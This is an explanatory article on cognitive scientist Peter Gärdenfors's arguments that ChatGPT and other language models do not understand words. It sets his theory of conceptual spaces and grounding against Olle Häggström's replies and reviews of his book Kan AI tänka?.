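# Peter Gärdenfors in the Swedish debate on whether ChatGPT and other language models understand

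## Gärdenfors's theory of meaning and his view of AI before ChatGPT

Peter Gärdenfors, professor emeritus of cognitive science at Lund University, developed the theory of conceptual spaces, in which the meaning of a word is a region in a geometric mental space. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he has argued in Swedish magazines, talks and the book *Kan AI tänka?* (Can AI think?, 2024) that the language models behind ChatGPT and its competitors imitate the patterns of language without understanding what the words mean. Others in Sweden, above all the mathematician Olle Häggström, dispute this.

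Gärdenfors formed most of his view long before ChatGPT existed. It rests on a theory of what concepts are and a claim about where words get their meaning. Both are easier to judge with some idea of how language models work.

### How a language model works

A neural network is a large set of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers that can be read as the coordinates of a point. Each layer then recalculates every vector based on the tokens around it, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The network computes its probabilities from the final vector.

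Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. They start out random, and training sets them. The training program feeds the network a stretch of real text, looks up the token that comes next, and computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. If the text is "she peeled the" and the next token is "banana", a network that gave "banana" a probability of 0.1 gets a penalty of 2.3, and one that gave it 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.7. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over enormous quantities of text. The finished model writes by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again.

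A network at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further to imitate good answers. They then let people or another model rank several of its answers, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. Newer training also rewards solutions that a computer can check, for instance in mathematics and programming. Many current models also take in images. "It only predicts the next word" therefore describes the first stage better than the product people use.

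An older and simpler method of making word vectors shows where the information comes from. *Interacting Conceptual Spaces I* (Bolt, Coecke and colleagues, 2017) describes how to count the words that appear near a given word. If "dog" appears near "cat" 19 times in a collection of texts, near "companion" 25 times and near "cuisine" twice, its vector is (19, 25, 2). Words used in similar surroundings get similar vectors, so "win" and "lose" come out almost the same, as Bolt and colleagues point out. A language model largely avoids this problem, because what follows "they won" differs from what follows "they lost", and a network that ignored the difference would predict badly. But a model trained only on text has the same kind of evidence as the counting method, namely which words occur with which.

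### Conceptual spaces

In *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, Gärdenfors (2004) starts with the ways things can resemble one another and introduces words only afterwards. Each of these ways, such as weight, brightness, pitch or temperature, is a quality dimension with its own geometry. Weight is a half-line that begins at zero, while hue is a circle. Dimensions that are inseparable form a domain. For example, a colour that has a hue must also have a saturation and a brightness. A conceptual space consists of one or more domains. An object is a point with a coordinate on every dimension, and the distance between two points measures how unlike the two objects are.

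A concept is a region of the space, and Gärdenfors's central proposal is that natural concepts are convex. If x and y fall under such a concept, so does every point on the straight line between them, given by tx + (1 − t)y for t between 0 and 1. For example, if two shades count as red, any shade between them does too. Wheeler and Natarajan (2023), who use the theory to design communication systems, write the condition in this form for a property within a single domain in *Knowledge-Driven Semantic Communication Enabled by the Geometry of Meaning*. A concept may combine several domains, as "light red square" combines a region of colour space with a number of sides. The formula suits dimensions that behave like number lines. A circular dimension such as hue needs another definition of "between", and Gärdenfors requires only that some notion of betweenness make sense.

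The theory fits well with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people regard some members of a category as more typical than others, for example a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. This finding is hard to explain on the older view that concepts are defined by necessary and sufficient conditions, because every bird would then be equally a bird. In Gärdenfors's theory, the most typical member, the prototype, lies in the middle of a convex region. The regions can also be derived from the prototypes by assigning every other point to the nearest one. This divides the whole space into convex regions, a pattern that mathematicians call a Voronoi tessellation.

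In an invented example, fruit is rated from 0 to 10 for sweetness and for sourness, and the prototypes are lemon at (2, 9), apple at (6, 4) and banana at (8, 1). Someone rates an unfamiliar fruit (5, 6). Its distance is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, from lemon; √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, from apple; and √(3² + 5²), or about 5.8, from banana. Apple is the nearest prototype, so the new fruit counts as an apple.

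The apple region is convex because it is the overlap of two convex areas, and such an overlap is always convex. With s for sweetness and r for sourness, the points nearer to apple than to lemon are those where 8s − 10r is greater than −33, and the points nearer to apple than to banana are those where 4s − 6r is less than 13. Each area is everything on one side of a straight line, which makes it convex. Three stored points are enough to sort every fruit that the two scales can describe, which is a good part of the theory's appeal as an account of how people learn concepts from few examples. Describing real fruit would also require colour, shape and texture.

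The evidence for convexity is strongest in the areas of perception that researchers understand best. Gärdenfors cites a 1961 study in which Fairbanks and Grubb recorded American vowels and had listeners identify them. The samples of each vowel formed a convex region when plotted by two of their frequencies. He conjectures that every colour word in every language also names a convex region, and he finds strong support in Berlin and Kay's *Basic Color Terms*, though he grants that their work concerns only the basic colour words. There is much less evidence outside the senses. He writes that researchers have only a sketchy understanding of the dimensions by which people sort shapes, and that the general lack of knowledge about dimensions is the main obstacle to applying the theory. He also says that convexity is necessary for a natural concept but perhaps not sufficient.

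A language model's vectors also represent things as points, with nearness meaning similarity. But in a conceptual space for fruit, a taster can detect sweetness, and a step along that axis changes the fruit in a way anyone can check. A single coordinate in a word vector usually has no such interpretation, and training gave it its value because that value improved predictions. "Lemon" ends up close to "sour" because people write the two words together.

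Gärdenfors's own account weakens this contrast, because it holds that many human dimensions do not come straight from the senses either. Some are innate or nearly so, and children have to work out others. Until about the age of five, for example, they confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass. He says that Newton's distinction between mass and weight has "scant sensory support" and that people acquire it by learning the theory. If a student can learn a new dimension largely from lessons and books, it is fair to ask how much of the rest a machine could recover from text. Researchers have since tried to extract conceptual spaces from language models.

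### Three levels of representation

In *Symbolic, Conceptual and Subconceptual Representations*, Gärdenfors places his geometry between two older pictures of the mind. On the symbolic level, thinking consists of manipulating sentences in an inner language by rules that depend only on the sentences' form. Classical AI worked this way. The subconceptual level consists of associations between very many small elements, and he places neural networks there. The conceptual level, with its dimensions and distances, lies in the middle and is meant to explain how symbols can arise out of associations. He presents the levels as complementary and says they can also be seen as three perspectives on a single system.

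Gärdenfors argues that symbolic AI leaves out the hard part, which is explaining where new predicates come from and how their meaning shifts with experience. A logical program combines predicates such as "green" and "raven" but takes them as given. He is less critical of neural networks. A network may sort its input correctly, but we may still be unable to tell what it represents, and there is "no general recipe" for finding the conceptual meaning of its dimensions.

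That remark applies well to language models, but it concerns what observers know about a network and does not show that the network has no concepts. Gärdenfors even writes that representations in neural networks are generally intrinsic, which he denies of symbolic programs. Following Palmer, he calls a representation intrinsic if it shares the structure of what it represents (ages shown as rectangles of different heights) and extrinsic if it needs a rule to interpret it (an age written in digits). The three levels alone therefore do not rule out a network that understands. The case against language models has to come from his views on how words connect with the world.

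### Grounding and the body

Grounding is the connection between a word and what it is about, for instance through perception and action. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a symbolic AI program can mean anything if the program explains each one only by other symbols. Someone trying to learn an unknown language from a dictionary written only in that language faces the same problem. Gärdenfors suggests that the problem arises only for those who start with empty symbols. His own theory starts instead with a space of qualities, which animals can have without language.

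Gärdenfors (1995) applies this to reading in *Human Communication*, where he writes that understanding a text requires "the ability to make the connection between it and what the words mean". He ties what words mean to perception and memory. The words call up image schemas, which are abstract pictures built from simple structures such as a container or a path to a goal, and the reader assembles these into an inner scene. Information in the human sense therefore exists only when somebody interprets a message, while books and computers contain "physical tokens".

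Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on having a body that acts in the world as well as on the brain. In his 1999 essay *Cognitive science*, Gärdenfors writes that the brain's main task is to control the body and that it was not made for calculating. He gives the example of expert players of the computer game Tetris, who turn a falling piece with the keys faster than they can turn its image in their heads, so pressing the keys is part of their thinking. He also reports the view of the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson that many words, including prepositions, start with a bodily meaning and extend it by metaphor.

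Gärdenfors brought these ideas to Swedish readers in *Hur orden får mening* (How words get their meaning). Martin Gustafsson of Åbo Akademi University in Finland reviewed the book in *Gärdenfors ger sin mening, väl medveten om att det finns alternativa synsätt* (2022). According to his review, the book holds that meanings are mental schemas of the same kind as those that arise when we see, hear, taste, smell and touch. People asked to think of a horse form an image definite enough that they can say which way its head is turned.

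Private images would not give two people a common language, so the book adds cooperation to its account of meaning. It describes a simulation by Gerhard Jäger and Robert van Rooij in which a sender and a receiver each have a colour disc and a few meaningless symbols. The computer shows the sender a point on the disc, the sender picks a symbol, and the receiver guesses the point. The closer the guess is to the original point, the more both score. After enough rounds, the two divide the disc among the symbols in nearly the same way.

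Gustafsson praises the book's candour about rival views but criticises its foundations. He asks what image belongs to "and", "of" or "not". His more serious objection starts from Gärdenfors's own argument against the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of an innate inner language, which is that one would still have to explain how the inner language gets its meaning. Gustafsson replies that the same holds for inner pictures, since the image of a horse would serve equally well for "stallion", "mammal" or "a horse is standing there staring". He argues that the simulation does not help either, because it assumes from the start that both players have identical discs and that a symbol can stand for a point.

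Gärdenfors can partly answer this objection. In his 1999 essay he calls image-like representations inherently meaningful, and a space in which distances match felt similarities does resemble its subject in a way that a string of letters does not. But many things resemble each other without one meaning the other, and resemblance does not determine whether a representation means "horse" or "stallion". Gustafsson does not discuss AI, but his objection bears on it. If perceptual schemas do not by themselves give words their meaning, then a machine's lack of them does not by itself prove that its words are meaningless. Gustafsson prefers to look for meaning in shared human practices. That approach does not establish that a chatbot's words have meaning either, because the chatbot may only produce the wording of those practices without taking part in them.

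### His writing on AI before ChatGPT

Gärdenfors's doubts about AI go back at least to the early 1990s. In *Varför finns det inga riktiga robotar?* (Why are there no real robots?), an essay from about 1993, he and Balkenius ask why nobody can build a machine as capable as a cockroach. They answer that AI researchers had built the chimney of a house without foundations, because they had started with planning and reasoning, which evolution produced last, and skipped the rest. A proper robot would need perception, reflexes and motivation at the bottom, then a layer that learns from experience, and on top of these an inner model of the world in which it can try out actions before performing them. Learning in such a robot would depend directly on perception and action.

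In the same essay, Gärdenfors and Balkenius are optimistic about neural networks, which cope with damage and learn from their mistakes. They call these networks the right building blocks for a robot of this kind. They were thus recommending the technology that later produced ChatGPT, and the old criticism that AI treats thinking as symbol manipulation does not apply to it. The criticism about foundations still applies, because a network that learns from text alone also starts with language and lacks what should come before it.

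Gärdenfors repeatedly returned to the subject in Swedish magazines. His Lund University Cognitive Science bibliography, *Peter Gärdenfors*, includes *Hjärnan är inte en dator* (The brain is not a computer) from 2002. He and Balkenius wrote *Intelligenta lösningar behöver inte vara mänskliga* (Intelligent solutions need not be human) for the magazine *Axess* in 2003. In 2010 the journal *Ord och Bild* published his one-page *Hjärnan som dator*, whose subtitle describes the idea of the brain as a computer as a failed research programme.

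In 1995 Gärdenfors looked forward to word processors that would give smart advice on the style and content of a text, which language models now do. He also imagined programs that turn a written story into pictures, and thought that these required basic research into how people convert images into words and back. Developers instead built image generators by training them on huge numbers of captioned pictures, without first doing that research. He also wrote that no program would match a trusted secretary until the computer understood the text. Someone who finds that a language model now does the secretary's work can conclude either that it understands or that the work never required understanding.

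Gärdenfors gave his plainest verdict on a talking machine in the 1999 essay, where he wrote that ELIZA "understands absolutely nothing of its input". ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by spotting words such as "mother" and returning one of a few preset replies. Gärdenfors wrote that people took it seriously because we are too willing to ascribe intelligence to anything that responds appropriately a few times. One could see how simple ELIZA was by reading its program, but that method can't settle whether a network with billions of weights understands.

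## 2023 to spring 2024: whether ChatGPT understands words

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Gärdenfors and Olle Häggström spoke at the science festival in Gothenburg. Häggström is a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology. According to Lund University's *Peter Gärdenfors på Vetenskaps-festivalen i Göteborg om mänskligt och artificiellt tänkande* (2023), they discussed "Mänskligt och artificiellt tänkande" (Human and artificial thinking) in a session of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Häggström also wrote about the question in an essay on his blog on 23 April 2023, but did not mention Gärdenfors. Gärdenfors wrote about it in a book review for the magazine *Sans* in spring 2024, where he named Häggström among the researchers he disagrees with.

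### Häggström's test

Häggström (2023), in *Are large language models intelligent?*, starts with a question that takes several steps to answer. Michael is in France's most famous museum, looking at its most famous painting, whose artist reminds him of a cartoon character. Which country does the object in the character's hand come from? Google's language model PaLM identified the Louvre, then the *Mona Lisa*, Leonardo da Vinci and the Ninja Turtle named Leonardo. It answered that the turtle's sword, a katana, comes from Japan.

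Häggström writes that if a person answered like this, we would obviously call it reasoning. Anyone who refuses to say the same of PaLM therefore needs an argument that shows such systems cannot be intelligent without also showing that people cannot be. People are intelligent, so an argument that rules them out must contain a mistake. He goes through seven common arguments and concludes that all of them would also rule out people.

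He wrote this during a dispute in the Swedish press. In February 2023 Devdatt Dubhashi, Moa Johansson and David Sumpter had accused him of scaremongering in *Göteborgs-Posten*, as Häggström (2023) recounts on his blog. In April the entrepreneur and former member of parliament Mathias Sundin wrote in *Aftonbladet* that ChatGPT cannot think and is not even slightly intelligent.

The test is logically sound, but it can only rule out arguments. Ruling out all seven does not establish that a language model is intelligent, and someone whose argument fails can revise it to name a relevant difference between models and people.

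One of the seven is that a language model only predicts the next word. Häggström replies that this confuses the goal of the training with what the trained network does. Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, yet nobody would say that a traffic safety adviser who recommends seat belts is merely trying to procreate. He finds it just as silly to say that GPT-4 is merely predicting words when it argues for seat belts. The comparison shows that a simple training goal can produce complicated abilities, just as a network that has to predict what comes after "37 × 48 =" does best if it can multiply. It doesn't show which abilities or aims a particular model has acquired, and finding that out requires studying the model.

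He responds similarly to the complaint that a language model is just matrix multiplication, pointing out that a brain consists of atoms, none of which is intelligent.

Another objection is that language models lack a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. Häggström thinks GPT-4's behaviour strongly suggests that it has one, and cites a Microsoft report in which GPT-4 wrote code that draws a unicorn. He argues that we accept the same kind of evidence that other people have world models. Introspection tells each of us only about our own world model, so he does not count the lack of introspective evidence against GPT-4.

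But there is a better reason to treat people and language models differently. Other people have brains like ours, so similar behaviour probably has a similar cause. Häggström uses this reasoning to explain why he assumes that other people are conscious. A language model works differently and has taken in far more text than anyone could read, so it might produce some of the same behaviour from memory. Its behaviour is therefore still evidence of understanding, but weaker evidence than the same behaviour in a person.

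He replies that intelligence concerns what someone can do, while consciousness concerns whether it feels like anything to be them, and that neither obviously requires the other. He adds that even if intelligence did require consciousness, we still would not know that language models lack it. In February he had described himself as agnostic about whether a conscious AI is possible.

Understanding is hard to place on either side of this division. Häggström's essay is about intelligence, which he treats as an ability, so good answers are direct evidence of it. For Gärdenfors, understanding a text depends on what happens inside the reader, and a system might give good answers without the same thing happening inside it. The two could therefore agree about everything ChatGPT can do and still disagree about whether it understands.

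### Senses and text as links to the world

Häggström comes closest to Gärdenfors's theory when he discusses grounding, the link between a word and what it is about. The objection is that a model that has never seen or felt a chair cannot know what "chair" stands for. Häggström points out that he can think about the Big Bang, quarks, unicorns and the number 42 without having experienced any of them. He expects the answer that people build such ideas on simpler words, which they learned from things they could see and touch, and replies, with Immanuel Kant, that nobody has direct access to chairs either. Information about a chair reaches the brain through light waves and nerve signals, and reaches the language model through text. He sees no difference important enough to give one of them grounding and deny it to the other.

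Gärdenfors can accept the part about Kant. In his later book, quoted by Bergström (2025), he writes that we experience "our brain's construction of the world". The dispute is therefore about what kind of link is good enough, and his theory suggests two differences that might matter.

One difference concerns similarity. Two similar shades of red cause similar signals in the eye, so the brain registers the similarity without anyone describing it. The strings "crimson" and "scarlet" do not resemble each other in this way, so a model has to learn from people's sentences that the colours are close. The other difference is action. Someone who mistakes a shadow for a step can find out by putting a foot there. A network in training also has its predictions corrected, but only by what somebody wrote next, never by the thing described.

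An argument built on these differences meets condition (b), because people have senses and can act. Whether it also meets (a) is less clear. Its defender would have to show either that text does not contain enough information to make up for the missing senses, or that a system which gets the information from text still lacks grounding. People who are blind from birth can learn from what others say that orange is closer to red than to blue, although they have other senses to build on, which a model trained only on text does not. Text also has one advantage over light, because the people who wrote it had already sorted the world into concepts.

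Researchers can measure how much of the structure of colour or space a network recovers from text, but they cannot learn from such measurements whether the right structure is enough for meaning. Gärdenfors faces this difficulty too, since Gustafsson objected to his theory on the grounds that a mental picture does not mean "horse" just because it resembles a horse.

### Gärdenfors's review in *Sans*

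In *Why AI won't take over the world*, Gärdenfors (2024) reviewed *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* by the AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith. Smith points out in *LLMs and practical knowledge* that the book came out in November 2022, the same month as ChatGPT.

Gärdenfors begins with the AI researchers who claim that AI will soon become AGI, a system with all the intellectual abilities of humans. He names Häggström, Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark. This overstates Häggström's position. When his critics in *Göteborgs-Posten* attributed a similar timetable to him, Häggström replied that he had only reported that more and more experts considered ten to twenty years fully possible. His own estimate covered a much wider range.

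Gärdenfors finds Häggström's definition of AGI more precise than Bostrom's. Häggström defines it by a list of abilities such as memory, logical thinking and planning. Gärdenfors then cites the psychologist William Stern, who defined intelligence as the ability to consciously adapt one's thinking to new requirements. Gärdenfors writes that AI systems have limited intelligence by this standard, because they cannot handle cases outside the domain of their training. He does not accept IQ tests as evidence, since a program could get top marks by exploiting the limited patterns in the tests.

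This standard is difficult to apply to a language model. The training text covers almost every subject, so it is unclear what lies outside the domain. PaLM's training text probably did not include the question about Michael, although it included every fact needed to answer it. Stern's definition of intelligence also contains the word "consciously", and Häggström wants to keep consciousness out of the definition.

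In the review, Gärdenfors mixes his own opinions with Landgrebe and Smith's. He attributes to them the view that human dialogues vary too much for anyone to collect enough data to teach a machine to take part in them. He makes other claims about language models without attributing them, but they agree with what he had written before, so he evidently shares them. He writes that the models find complex patterns in sequences of words and mimic them, but "they do not interpret them", and that they have no intentions behind what they write. Their answers become flatter the longer one chats with them, because they lose track of the context. They also work only with text, whereas people talking to each other also use tone of voice, glances, facial expressions and gestures.

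The points about context and gesture apply to the products of that time. The first version of ChatGPT could hold only about 3,000 words of conversation, so it lost the beginning of a long chat. Developers have since raised that limit many times over and added images and sound. If these shortcomings were why a model did not understand, each improvement should have brought it closer to understanding.

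The claim that models do not interpret words is more fundamental, but Gärdenfors gives no separate argument for it in the review. A reader has to supply one from his theory of meaning, and that argument again rests on the difference between senses and text.

He also rejects a comparison between GPT-4, which supposedly has the equivalent of a hundred billion neurons, and the human brain, which has eighty to a hundred billion. He writes that the brain also depends on substances such as dopamine and oxytocin, which have no counterpart in an AI system. This is a good answer to anyone who infers intelligence from the number of neurons. To show that the machine does not understand, he would also have to show that understanding depends on those substances or on something only they can do.

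Others in Sweden voiced similar doubts without addressing Gärdenfors's arguments. The physicist Ulf Danielsson said in Uppsala University's *Ulf Danielsson* (2023) that the debate often humanises the technology, and he feared that people would stop thinking for themselves out of convenience. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) wrote that AI generally lacks people's sense of context and does not adapt very well to unexpected circumstances.

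### Whether mathematics rules out a thinking machine

As Gärdenfors summarises them, Landgrebe and Smith mainly argue that human intelligence arises when a brain interacts with a body, and the body with other people and its surroundings. They argue that such a system is too complex for any mathematical model, so AI systems, which are mathematical models, cannot reproduce human intelligence. Gärdenfors agrees with much of this. He himself writes that the brain is not a machine and that nobody could upload one to a computer.

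Ergodicity is central to the argument. In Gärdenfors's slightly simplified definition, a system is ergodic if data collected about it become representative of its behaviour in the long run. A die is ergodic in this sense because anyone who rolls it enough times learns how often each face comes up, and the same frequencies hold for later rolls.

A simple betting game is an example of a non-ergodic system. Each player starts with 100 kronor and tosses a fair coin every round. Heads increases the player's money by 50 per cent and tails reduces it by 40 per cent. The average over a very large number of players grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps going gets about as many heads as tails, and each pair of heads and tails multiplies the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In the long run almost every player loses nearly everything, while a few very lucky ones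 keep the average up, so the average is very different from what a typical player ends up with.

Landgrebe and Smith hold that most natural systems are non-ergodic and that computers can model only ergodic ones. The betting game is a counterexample to this simplified version of the second claim, because any computer can simulate it. The game is easy to simulate because we know its rules. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that nobody knows the rules of a brain or a conversation and that past data do not reveal them. This reply is more plausible, but it is a claim about what we know and can learn.

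Gärdenfors thinks that the authors are probably right about most natural systems but cannot prove it. An insect's behaviour might be ergodic even if its individual cells are not, in which case one could describe the whole animal completely without being able to calculate what its parts do. He offers this only as a possibility for simple organisms, but it also weakens the argument about humans. If behaviour can be described even when the parts producing it cannot be calculated, the complexity of human cells does not by itself show that human conversation cannot be modelled.

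William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, makes a more general objection. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". It may mean that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim and compare it to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine for every possible program whether it will ever stop, by showing that assuming one exists leads to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no proof of this kind in their book, only evidence that existing methods fail. He compares their argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

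He adds that a machine would not need a perfect model, since people also act on incomplete knowledge. A self-driving car, for example, only has to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection and say that we have no idea how to model such a system at any level of exactness. But they still assume that an intelligent machine has to be a model of the human system. For Rapaport, the goal of AI is to produce the same abilities by whatever method works. The engineers who built language models did not first work out how the brain produces speech.

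Rapaport nevertheless agrees with Gärdenfors about ChatGPT and says that it does not understand what it is "saying". One can reject the proof that machines will never think and still deny that ChatGPT does. Someone who accepted the proof could also think that a language model understands some words, because AGI requires much more than that.

### Whether words need a speaker's intention

Gärdenfors writes that we cannot build machines with intentions because we know too little about how intentions arise in humans. This would be convincing if engineers had to design every ability of a machine, but neural networks acquire abilities through training, including many that nobody can fully explain. Häggström's seat belt example is about the possibility of a machine gaining an ability that nobody designed.

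Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give a more detailed version of the argument from intention in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would say that her statement is false, even though it would be true if "bat" were read as "baseball bat". What she meant therefore helps to determine what she said. They extend this to all words, because any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, and something has to determine which language the speaker is using. The speaker needs only a concept of the animal that leads her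 to say "bat", not a conscious decision.

They give several reasons why a language model has nothing comparable. It processes tokens, which need not be words or other units of meaning. It is trained only on which tokens follow which, so any beliefs it had would be about tokens. Engineers also train the same type of network on proteins and brain scans, and the network cannot detect that its vectors stand for language.

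They also write that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the sports equipment. That is true only of the vector the model starts with. It soon computes different numbers for the two meanings, as it does for "bank" beside "river" or "savings", and these numbers affect what it writes next. This looks rather like the link between a concept and behaviour that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita. They can still object that the numbers are not about animals, because one could interpret them in countless other ways. But that is the grounding problem again, so the argument from intention does not give Gärdenfors an independent reason to deny that models understand.

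Some philosophers think that words can get their reference from outside the speaker's head. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She knows nothing else about him and repeats the claim. The claim is false, since Gödel proved incompleteness, but it is still about Peano, because Lucy got the name from people who use it for him. A language model also gets its words from people who use them to refer to things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least implicitly intend to use the name as others do. If she gave the name to her pet aardvark, her use of it would no longer refer to the mathematician.

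They think readers supply the meaning of a chatbot's answer. If an ant left a trail in the sand that by chance looked like Sita's sentence, we could read it, but the ant would not have said anything. They call what the reader adds "ersatz meaning", and accept that people can gain knowledge this way.

The ant is a poor comparison in one respect, since its trail resembles English by accident, while a language model produces English because it was trained on English text. The philosopher Jessica Pepp, who has held a research fellowship at Uppsala University, gives more weight to this connection to the training text. In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp uses a distinction from the philosopher David Kaplan. On a subjectivist view, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them. On a consumerist view, they get it from the language, whatever the user has in mind.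 Pepp argues that human speech has meaning in both ways and a language model's output only in the consumerist way, but that this is still real meaning.

If Pepp is right, Gärdenfors can say that ChatGPT intends nothing and still accept that its sentences have their usual English meanings. This wouldn't imply that ChatGPT understands them, since a sentence can have a meaning in English even if whatever produced it doesn't understand English. However, his 1995 remark about "physical tokens" in books and computers is closer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's position. On that view, a chatbot's answer, like a printed page, becomes meaningful when a person reads it. Whether the chatbot could interpret its answer itself then depends on whether it can connect the words with the world.

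## Autumn 2024 to 2025: the book Kan AI tänka? and its reception

Gärdenfors made his case at book length in *Kan AI tänka? Om människor, djur och robotar* (Can AI think? On humans, animals and robots), which Fri Tanke published in 2024. Lund University's *AI lacks common sense*, an undated interview about the book, gives its original title as "How Humans, Animals and Robots Think". The book describes at length how people and animals think before turning to language models. Gärdenfors also discussed it in English on a 2024 Lund University podcast, *Can AI think?*, whose topics included the difficulty of defining consciousness and the effects of AI on working life.

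Few published replies name him. The most detailed are two reviews, one by the philosopher Lars Bergström in *Filosofisk tidskrift* and one by Hedlund (2025), a political scientist at Lund University, in *Statsvetenskaplig tidskrift*.

### Bodies, motives and will

Hedlund gives the fuller account of the book's argument. Gärdenfors asks what each part of thinking evolved to do, and then whether an AI system has anything comparable. An animal has to keep its body in balance (homeostasis). When it runs short of food or sleep, it becomes hungry or tired, which motivates it to eat or rest. Its needs compete, so it must also be able to set one aside temporarily to satisfy another. Gärdenfors therefore sees the brain as a servant of the body's interests, not as the boss, an idea Bergström finds worth thinking about.

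Gärdenfors writes that to want something is to have "a conscious idea of a goal and a motivation to strive towards it". An AI system can choose between options according to principles fixed in advance, but according to Hedlund, Gärdenfors denies that it has consciousness or motivation, so by his definition it has no will. In his account, fear prepares the body for danger, and the feeling of fear makes an animal attend to whatever caused it. He argues that without emotions and motivation there would be no learning, and people could not judge what their knowledge is worth.

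This is a plausible account of why animals think as they do, but it is weaker as an argument about machines. Animals may have evolved to learn through hunger and fear, but there may be other ways to learn. Engineers trained language models successfully without giving them either. Gärdenfors could answer that nothing matters to a language model, however well it has learned. That may well be true, but then the argument is about caring, and a system might solve many problems without caring about any of them.

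### A toddler, a crow, a rat and a pilot

In the Lund University interview, Gärdenfors says that a two-year-old is better than an AI system at causal thinking, or grasping that one event causes another. Children learn at preschool what happens when they bite a friend or say certain words. They also learn by falling, throwing things and building with blocks, which is why he connects causal thinking with embodied cognition.

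A barometer falls before a storm but does not cause it. Someone who only reads weather records might not discover this, but someone who can push the needle down will find out at once. Toddlers spend much of the day experimenting like this. *Vetenskapen säger* (2025), a booklet on AI from Kungl. Vetenskapsakademien (the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences), similarly states, without mentioning Gärdenfors, that most AI methods rely on correlations and are poor at telling cause from effect. It also contrasts small children, who need to see only a few cats to recognise a real, drawn or photographed one, with AI systems, which need a very large number of pictures.

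Text is an unusual record, however, because it includes people's accounts of experiments, repairs and accidents. A model trained on the sentence "I tightened the valve and the leak stopped" gets a report of an intervention, though someone else carried it out. When developers reward a model for writing a program that works, the model's own output also has consequences that affect its training, if only inside a computer. The lack of a body is a reason to expect causal thinking to be harder for a language model, but it does not establish that the model has none. Researchers can test whether it does.

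The interview's next example is about other people's intentions. A two-year-old can understand why one person is waving and another is swatting at a fly, while an AI system "only 'sees' two different hand movements". The movements may look much alike, but the two people are trying to do different things. The child also sees the fly, or the friend across the street, and a system that takes in video could use the same clues. If it labelled every case correctly, Gärdenfors could still say that it had sorted the movements without grasping the reasons for them. He would need a further test to show the difference, such as asking what the person will do once the fly has gone. The interview explains AI's difficulty with sarcasm in the same way, since the listener has to work out an intention that the words alone do not reveal.

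Crows bend steel wire into tools for reaching food, and they hide food and find it again several months later. They do this without human language, which supports Gärdenfors's old view that perception and action come first. The interview's conclusion is that AI cannot make tools or plan as crows do, because it does not understand cause and effect in the physical world. The qualification "as crows do" is needed because a chess program also plans in an ordinary sense when it examines sequences of future moves, but it does so in a world with a few exact rules and no physical materials to handle.

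The rat experiments are meant to show empathy. A rat gets a reward for pressing a lever, but each press also gives another rat an electric shock. The rat stops pressing and goes without the reward. This is better evidence of empathy than a friendly manner would be, because the rat gives something up. But the rat may simply find the other animal's distress unpleasant and want it to end. An engineer could write a program that stops pressing whenever another agent gets a shock, and nobody would credit it with empathy for that. The rat is supposed to differ from the program because it feels something, so the comparison depends on knowing which systems have feelings.

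Gärdenfors uses the pilot to illustrate judgment. He says artificial systems handle routine situations much better than people do, but a pilot can often cope with an unfamiliar situation by using judgment and earlier experience. Similarly, he says programs that examine mammograms are precise, but a person has to supervise them in case an image departs from earlier patterns. He calls such systems backward-looking because they work only with the material they were trained on, which also limits their creativity.

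Pilots also draw on their past, as the phrase "earlier experience" implies. Häggström makes this kind of reply in his 2023 essay. He says he knows that dogs have four legs because he learned it, and that snakes are dangerous perhaps because his ancestors' evolution prepared him to know it. People can derive new facts from old ones, but so can language models. On creativity, he follows Alan Turing's reply to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. Lovelace held that a machine creates nothing because its programmer has already put in everything it does. Turing replied that genes, teachers and surroundings have likewise put in whatever a person does, and he proposed calling people creative if they produce something nobody had anticipated.

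Häggström's reply refutes the claim that anything dependent on past material must be uncreative. It does not refute a weaker version of Gärdenfors's claim, that people can go further beyond their experience than machines can. That difference is one of degree and can change as the systems improve.

### Common sense instead of intelligence

These examples also explain why Gärdenfors wants to drop the word "intelligence", which he calls "inane and limited" in the Lund University interview. He says that IQ tests are narrow, that they do not measure how people act in the world, and that education raises the score. He also says that women did better than men on the first tests, and that the designers then increased the mathematical part and cut the language part to make the averages equal. If test designers can decide how groups compare by choosing the questions, the score is a poor guide to general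 mental ability.

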